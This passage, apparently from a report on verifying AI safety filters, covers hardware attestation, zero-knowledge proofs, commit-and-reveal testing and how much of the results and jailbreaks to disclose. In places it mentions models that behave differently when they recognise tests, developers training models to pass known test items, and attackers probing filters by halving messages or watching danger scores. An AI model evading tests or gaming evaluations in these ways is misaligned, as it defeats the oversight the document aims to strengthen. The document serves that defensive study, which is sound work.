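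When a user later sends a message, an enclave loads the model and checks that its hash matches the one in the log. It then returns the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the message, the answer and the score. The developer therefore can't test one model and then serve another without the user noticing. A user could also keep the statement to show in court which model gave a disputed answer, even if the developer had since replaced the model.

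The prototype ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, because the enclave had little memory and no graphics processor, the chip that normally runs AI models. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer would take almost three minutes. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost, and most of the 48-fold difference came from the slower kind of chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on graphics processors could reduce the total to about five times the normal cost.

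The signed score applies only to what the enclave tested. If the company adds a filter or new instructions around the model, the audit has to include them, or the proof will cover only part of the product. Attestation also doesn't help if the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them, because the tested model and the one in use are identical. For example, attestation would have confirmed that a Volkswagen with a defeat device was running the certified software on the road, because the device was part of that software.

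| Problem | Covert tests after release | Test for a changed model | Attestation with every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter for known testers | Reveal it | Usually misses it | Reveals it if it covers the filter's settings |
| Different model after the test | Reveal it if refusals change enough | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Safeguard off on some accounts | Reveal it if the test accounts are similar | Usually misses it | Reveals it |
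| Model that behaves differently in tests | Reveal it if the requests look real | Misses it | Misses it |

### Marbles and warheads

Attestation requires trusting the hardware's maker. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this by showing mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear disarmament. An inspector has to confirm that a warhead due for destruction is genuine, but its owner can't let the inspector learn how it works.

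They explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. Suppose it is 40. She secretly puts 60 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. Alice would have made the total 100 whatever number the cups held, so Bob learns only that the cups matched.

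If Alice cheats with 40 marbles in one cup and 30 in the other, she can prepare buckets with 60 and 70 so that both totals come to 100. But Bob chooses the pairing at random, so half the time he will count 110 and 90. If they run the procedure five times with fresh buckets, the chance that she goes undetected every time is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. After 20 rounds, it is about one in a million.

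In the warhead scheme, the inspector sends neutrons through a warhead onto a set of detectors. The owner has secretly loaded the detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce. If the warhead is genuine, the image and its negative add to a uniform reading, which reveals nothing about the design. The inspector also has a reference warhead, perhaps one chosen at random from a missile in service, and decides which detectors to use with which warhead, so the owner can't prepare special detectors for a fake. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the principle with arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads.

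The scheme shows only that the two warheads match. If both were fakes of the same design, they would pass. Likewise, if an AI company used such a scheme to prove it was running its registered filter, somebody would need to have tested that filter first.

### Checking a secret blocklist

Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer applied similar cryptography to secret blocklists in a 2023 paper, *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*. Some proposed systems would compare people's private images with a list of fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Users wouldn't see the list, and the company wouldn't see images that don't match it. Publishing the list could help offenders avoid detection, but if it stays secret, a government could have pictures of a protest added without users knowing.

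The paper offers three ways to check such a system. Outside groups can certify that they have approved the list, so that users don't have to trust the company alone. The company can prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list without revealing the list's contents. And the system can ensure that users eventually learn if it wrongly flagged one of their images and exposed it to the company.

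Each check has a gap. The outside groups may make mistakes or give in to pressure, and a proof about one protest photograph gives no assurance about the thousands that nobody asked about. A late notice can't undo the loss of privacy. Still, these checks would make it much harder for the company to misuse the list in secret, without requiring it to publish any entries.

An AI filter has no list of entries, so the company would have to prove that it did a calculation correctly. It would publish a commitment to its filter, a kind of sealed copy that it can't change later. With each answer, it would prove that it had run this filter on the text and that the text had passed. The user could check the proof without learning how the filter works, which would help the company keep attackers from studying the filter.

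### What companies offer today

Such proofs are still far too slow for a chatbot. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) note that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Ansari concluded in *Beyond Training* (September 2026) that proofs for the most advanced models would still take orders of magnitude more time and computing than a commercial service could bear. On that paper's scale, the technique is roughly five to ten years from use.

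A company could avoid most of the computing by producing proofs for only a sample of its answers. It would commit to a log of all its answers, and outsiders would choose 300 at random for proof. If the company had skipped the filter for 1 percent of messages, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At ten minutes each, the 300 proofs would take 50 hours of computing, which is practical for a filter of that size. Users would need a receipt for each message, so that the company couldn't leave the unfiltered ones out of the log.

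Attestation is much closer to use. Ansari found that none of the main AI services from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered programmers attested answers or zero-knowledge proofs. Amazon and Google already rent out the necessary enclaves, and Nvidia's recent AI chips support them. Ansari therefore blames the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that they could adapt existing systems within two to three years. Anthropic and Google do sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but the signatures let the companies' own systems recognise it later and don't prove to a user which model or filter produced an answer.

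Some consumer services already use attestation for privacy. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, an iPhone can check, before sending any data, that a server is running software Apple has published for inspection. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in 2025. Both are meant to keep personal data from the company running the service, not to show that a safety filter checked an answer.

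The chat company could start by attesting only its filter, which is usually much smaller than the model. An auditor would test the filter and publish its hash. The company would run the filter in an enclave that signs each verdict together with a hash of the answer, and the user's app would display only answers with a valid signature. The model could stay on ordinary servers, and the company could keep both the model and the filter secret.

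## Publishing results without teaching evasion

The chat company can prove which filter it runs without showing anyone how the filter works. But it also has to publish test results, and attackers will read them too. Suppose a tester finds that the filter catches 152 of 160 plainly worded requests for explosives, but only 10 of 40 disguised ones. If the company publishes both figures, customers learn where the filter is weak, and so do attackers. If it publishes only the total, 162 of 200, it hides the weakness from attackers but also from customers, who can check only what the company discloses.

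### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher's design must not depend on secrecy, so that it would not matter if the enemy stole it. Only the key, a short secret that the users can change, has to stay hidden. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of security and any flaw in the design exists whether or not anyone has described it.

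Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to argue that secrecy also changes who looks for flaws. Suppose examining a secret system costs $5,000 in time. A researcher with a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 reward can expect $1,000, so she doesn't look, but a criminal with the same chance of selling a flaw for $200,000 can expect $20,000, so he does. If the system were open and cost nothing to examine, both would look, and the researcher would have an even chance of finding the flaw first. Park and Park prove that, with enough people searching, criminals are more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one.

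The proof assumes that a researcher who finds a flaw can get it fixed. That is often true of ordinary software, but an AI filter learns from examples, and training it to block one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working. According to GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards, because these systems can't easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones.

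A filter also has no key. If its weights leak, attackers can try millions of wordings on their own computers, where the company can't see them or close their accounts. The company can retrain the filter, but the new version may share many of the old one's weaknesses. AI filters therefore can't yet fully meet Kerckhoffs's standard. The company has good reason to keep the weights and any working jailbreaks secret, but much less reason to hide how it tests the filter. Park and Park's idea of openness also includes paying researchers for reports and promising not to sue them, which a company can do without publishing any jailbreaks.

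### Four kinds of information

What the company should publish depends on how much each kind of information helps readers and attackers:

| Information | What readers can check | What it gives away | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Whether the claim is true | Where to look for weaknesses | Everyone, in broad categories |
| Test design | Whether the test was fair | Very little | Everyone |
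| Test items | Whether the requests were hard enough | Material for training the filter to pass | Auditors at once, the public later |
| Working bypasses | Whether the safeguard really failed | A way past it today | The company and a few vetted experts |

The company itself may misuse the test items. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the items could train a model to behave safely only on those tasks. The tester therefore has to keep the test items secret from the company, and any bypasses secret from the public.

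### Letters instead of names

GAO's investigators got attack plans from four AI platforms but couldn't publish them. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO randomly gave each platform a letter from A to D. GAO's public table lists each plan under its platform's letter, so readers can see that all four platforms failed, but not which company is behind which letter. ABC News reports that GAO redacted specific results and details of the models to prevent misuse, though it shared its findings with companies that asked.

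Leaving out the prompts was sensible. Other people can't repeat the tests exactly, but GAO has no product to sell and interviewed outside experts about the plans. Leaving out the names is harder to justify on safety grounds. All four platforms failed, so naming them wouldn't have pointed attackers to a single weak one. Using letters instead of names did prevent an unfair ranking, since GAO had tested each platform only once and on different scenarios. But it also means that a customer can't ask a company whether it has fixed its specific failure.

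For its leaderboard, FAR.AI instead named the models and withheld some of the attacks. Journalists have named one model and withheld another's name in the same article. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes experts at the UK's AI Security Institute getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The newspaper agreed to withhold that chatbot's name for safety reasons, but it named ChatGPT as the system that the same team had talked into giving hacking tips in about six hours.

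### Secret questions with public samples

MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that produces AI benchmarks, keeps its test prompts secret but publishes samples. Its AILuminate benchmark tests chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists 1,200 openly licensed demonstration prompts, 12,000 practice prompts that developers can use to improve their models, and 12,000 confidential prompts for the official test. The samples let outsiders judge what kind of prompts the benchmark contains.

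MLCommons forbids companies to publish results from the demonstration or practice tests. Otherwise, a company could adjust its model to the practice prompts until it got a good score, and then advertise that score. Such scores can be far too high. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) notes that the accuracy of some models fell by up to 13 percent when researchers tested them on new school mathematics problems written in the style of a well-known public test.

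Secret prompts also become less useful over time. MLCommons (2026) plans to replace prompts when they stop distinguishing between better and worse models, and keeps others in reserve. It cites a comparison of 26 AI benchmarks that scored how long each would stay useful. The median score was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons wants its rules for choosing and retiring prompts to be public so outsiders can criticise the method without seeing the prompts.

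To test a company's model, a tester normally has to send its secret prompts to the company's computers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. Google loaded its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) loaded encrypted AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. Both could use attestation to check what software the enclave was running. AVERI's staff then decrypted and graded the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

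This is a real advance on a 2024 trial, which used an old public model and five questions from a public dataset. But AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, some of which was proprietary, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge both problems. They found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, since the enclave adds less than 5 percent to the computing.

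### Totals from mock attacks

American nuclear power plants have to show that their guards could stop an armed attack, but a detailed report of a failed exercise would help attackers plan a real attack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore sends mock attackers to each plant every three years and publishes only totals. By law, it must report the results to Congress in both classified and unclassified form.

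The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 18 inspections in 2025, one of them at a nuclear fuel facility. Each should have included two exercises, but the NRC cancelled three of the 36, two because of bad weather and one because government funding had lapsed. It rated the guards' defence effective in 30 of the remaining 33, ineffective in two and marginal in one. A marginal rating means the guards saved at least part of a vital set of equipment but stopped the attackers too late to save all of it.

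These totals show that 2 of 33 exercises failed, or about 6 percent, though allowing for chance the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 percent. Readers can also see that the number of ineffective exercises has stayed between zero and two a year since 2018. Because the NRC counts the cancelled exercises, readers don't have to wonder whether it left out bad results.

But the totals don't explain why the NRC rated the findings from every ineffective exercise since 2018 as having very low security significance. That rating is surprising when the guards have just failed to stop a mock attack, though it may be right, for instance if a plant quickly corrected a small mistake. The details that might explain it are in an enclosure that the public can't read.

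The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes whether a security finding at an individual plant was of very low significance or worse. It has three grades for worse findings but doesn't tell the public which one applies. An AI company could similarly publish how often its safeguard catches undisguised harmful requests, warn that disguised ones get through more often, and give the exact rates for each disguise only to auditors.

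Readers who see only totals have to trust whoever ran the tests. The NRC plans to stop running the exercises itself after 2028 and instead watch one that the plant conducts. The public totals might look the same, but the plants would have more influence over how hard the tests are.

### Files that only some people may read

Some research is useful to defenders only in full detail, but that detail can make it dangerous to publish. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognised them. Jacob Beal, one of the researchers, ran 10,000 AI-modified versions of a toxin through screening software that his team makes, and it caught almost none of them, according to The Tech (2025).

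The researchers worked with the software's makers to repair it before publishing in the journal Science. The engineering news site GlobalSpec reports that the repaired tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences. The researchers had only computer predictions, so nobody knows how well the proteins would work in reality.

The published paper describes the problem and the results, but the hazardous data and code are not freely available. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds them and decides who may have them. A maker of screening software can apply for the files it needs to test a repair. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) also bases access on the level of risk.

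An AI company could give its working jailbreaks to a similar body. Other companies could test their own filters against them, and researchers could check whether a reported break was real. The company itself shouldn't decide who gets access, because it could refuse its critics. Even an independent body may turn away a capable researcher who works alone or at a university it has never heard of, so the body should publish its criteria and how many applicants it rejects.

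### Waiting for a repair

Wittmann and colleagues followed what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately and publishes it after giving the owner time to fix it. Hall and colleagues contrast this with full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything immediately and attackers may use the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

It is often unclear when an AI filter has been fully repaired. The repaired DNA screening tools still missed 3 percent of the most dangerous sequences. If the researchers had waited for a perfect repair, they might never have published. A company could also delay publication forever by promising that a better filter was nearly ready. A fixed deadline prevents this, and many software researchers allow 90 days for a repair before they publish.

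When the deadline comes, it is usually enough for the finder to report that an expert broke the filter, how long this took and whether the attack still works, without publishing the jailbreak itself. The method may also work on other companies' models, so the finder should warn those companies at the start and keep the method private until they have had time to respond.

The AI Security Institute also reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies, which try to fix them and then reply. But it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star. Private reports can strengthen a filter but don't help the public judge it.

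### Commit-and-reveal

If the test items stay secret, readers may suspect that somebody dropped the difficult ones after seeing the results. A tester can rule this out with a cryptographic commitment, such as the hash of the request list in the test with planted cases. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment reveals nothing about its contents (hiding), and nobody can open it to show different contents (binding). The hash of a file works as a commitment if the file includes a long random string.

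Suppose the chat company claims that its app misses fewer than 1 percent of plainly worded requests for explosives. As the rule of three's table for small numbers of errors shows, a tester needs 630 requests to support that claim if two may fail. The test could run like this:

1. On 1 March, the company publishes the hash of its filter and settings. The tester then puts the 630 requests, the grading instructions, the pass rule (no more than two failures) and a random string into a file, and publishes the file's hash.
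2. Over the next three weeks, the tester sends the requests from ordinary accounts. The app gives usable instructions twice, so it passes.
3. On 22 March, the tester gives the file and the answers to independent auditors. They compute the file's hash, compare it with the published one and grade the answers again.
4. On 1 December, after replacing the requests with new ones, the tester publishes the file. Anyone can now check the hash and judge whether the requests were hard enough.

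If the app had failed four times, nobody could have removed two requests or changed the limit to four, because the file would no longer have matched its hash. The file needs the random string because some contents are easy to guess. If the file contained only the pass rule, the company could hash "no more than one failure", "no more than two failures" and so on until it found a match.

The company has to commit to its filter before it sees any of the requests. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a certification process in which the developer receives the test data before committing to a model. A dishonest developer could then train a model to pass that particular test and commit to that model. The commitment would prove that the developer had used the certified model, but not that the model met the certified standard beyond that test.

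A commitment also can't stop someone from preparing twenty files and opening only the one with the best result. Testers should list every planned test in a public register with a date for opening it, and readers should count a file that stays closed as a failed test. A commitment doesn't make the requests any harder either, so the auditors have to read them.

Cruz and Aji would publish all the tasks after an AI contest, once every entrant has submitted a fixed model. That works for ordinary exam questions, but a request that contains a working jailbreak may still be dangerous when it is published. The tester should put such requests in a separate file that only the auditors open, and publish how many there are.

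### What each block gives away

Even if the company publishes nothing, attackers learn something every time its filter visibly blocks a message. Suppose a crude filter reacts to a single word in a message of 1,024 words. Someone who sends half the message learns which half contains the word, and can find it in about ten tries by repeatedly halving the text. This is harder with modern filters, which respond to the meaning of the whole message, but attackers can still learn from which versions get through.

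If the app also displayed the filter's danger score, attackers could see whether each change of wording brought them closer to the threshold. The app should therefore tell users that it blocked a message and roughly why, but give scores only to vetted testers. Hiding the blocks would reveal even less, but honest users objected when Anthropic placed unannounced restrictions on Claude Fable 5.

The company can also limit how often people probe the filter, for example by suspending an account after 20 blocked messages. An attacker who needs 1,000 tries would then need about 50 accounts. But a tester with 630 dangerous requests would need 32, because a good filter blocks nearly all of them. The attacker may buy the accounts, while a tester at a university may give up. Park and Park describe this effect, in which a burden placed on everyone mostly deters the people with the least to gain.

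A better policy is to keep the limits for the public and lift them for vetted testers. MLCommons has agreements with AI companies because thousands of its prompts would otherwise trigger their defences against abuse. But the company then knows which requests are tests, so testers should also send a smaller sample from accounts it doesn't know about.

Most parents and journalists will never become vetted testers, but they can check that the filter is on by using a harmless test input, such as a request for the imaginary crystal velmorite. Under strict testing limits, they can't measure how often the filter fails, so they depend on vetted testers for that. The company should publish its limits, who may apply for an exemption, and how many applicants it has refused.

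### A model public statement

A public statement has to combine all this on a page that a customer will read. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks testers to report which versions they tested, when they ran the tests, any hashes of unpublished plans, and how they decided what to withhold. MLCommons warns on a results page that a good score means only that the test found no critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe. The statement below follows both examples. Every name, number and date in it is invented.

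> This statement covers requests for instructions for making explosives, typed in English into our free app on default settings from 1 March to 31 May. It doesn't cover uploaded files or other companies' products that use our model. We used version 14 of our explosives filter throughout. Every hour, an outside computer sent the app a harmless test request, and the filter blocked 2,205 of 2,208. It missed three in a row on 9 April, when a server fault left users without the filter for between two and four hours. You can run the same test from the settings menu. In March, Example Laboratory sent 630 plainly worded requests from ordinary accounts and got usable instructions twice, which supports a miss rate below 1 in 100, with 95 percent confidence. Disguised requests get through more often. The laboratory also asked 4,740 harmless chemistry questions, and the app refused one, which supports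 a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000. In May, six outside experts attacked the filter for up to 40 hours each, on accounts that we agreed not to close. Two found a reusable jailbreak, after 22 and 35 hours, and the other four found none. Version 15, which replaced version 14 on 1 June, blocks both jailbreaks, but nobody has attacked it for as long. To let others check that we used the version we tested, we published the hash of version 14 on 1 March, before testing began. The laboratory chose 300 answers at random from the three months and checked the hardware's signed record of which filter had run. All 300 matched, so at most about 1 percent of answers could have come through a different filter or none. We are withholding the 630 requests, the catch rates for each disguise, and both jailbreaks, but Example University has all of them and has confirmed the figures above. The laboratory published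 the hash of its requests and pass rule on 1 March and will publish the requests on 1 December. The university will keep the jailbreaks private for as long as they work on any major AI product. We paid the laboratory, the university and the experts fixed fees, and we could not change or block their reports. These results don't show that the app is safe, and they don't apply to version 15, for which we will publish results by 1 September. If you think a figure here is wrong, you can write to Example University, which will investigate and publish its answer.
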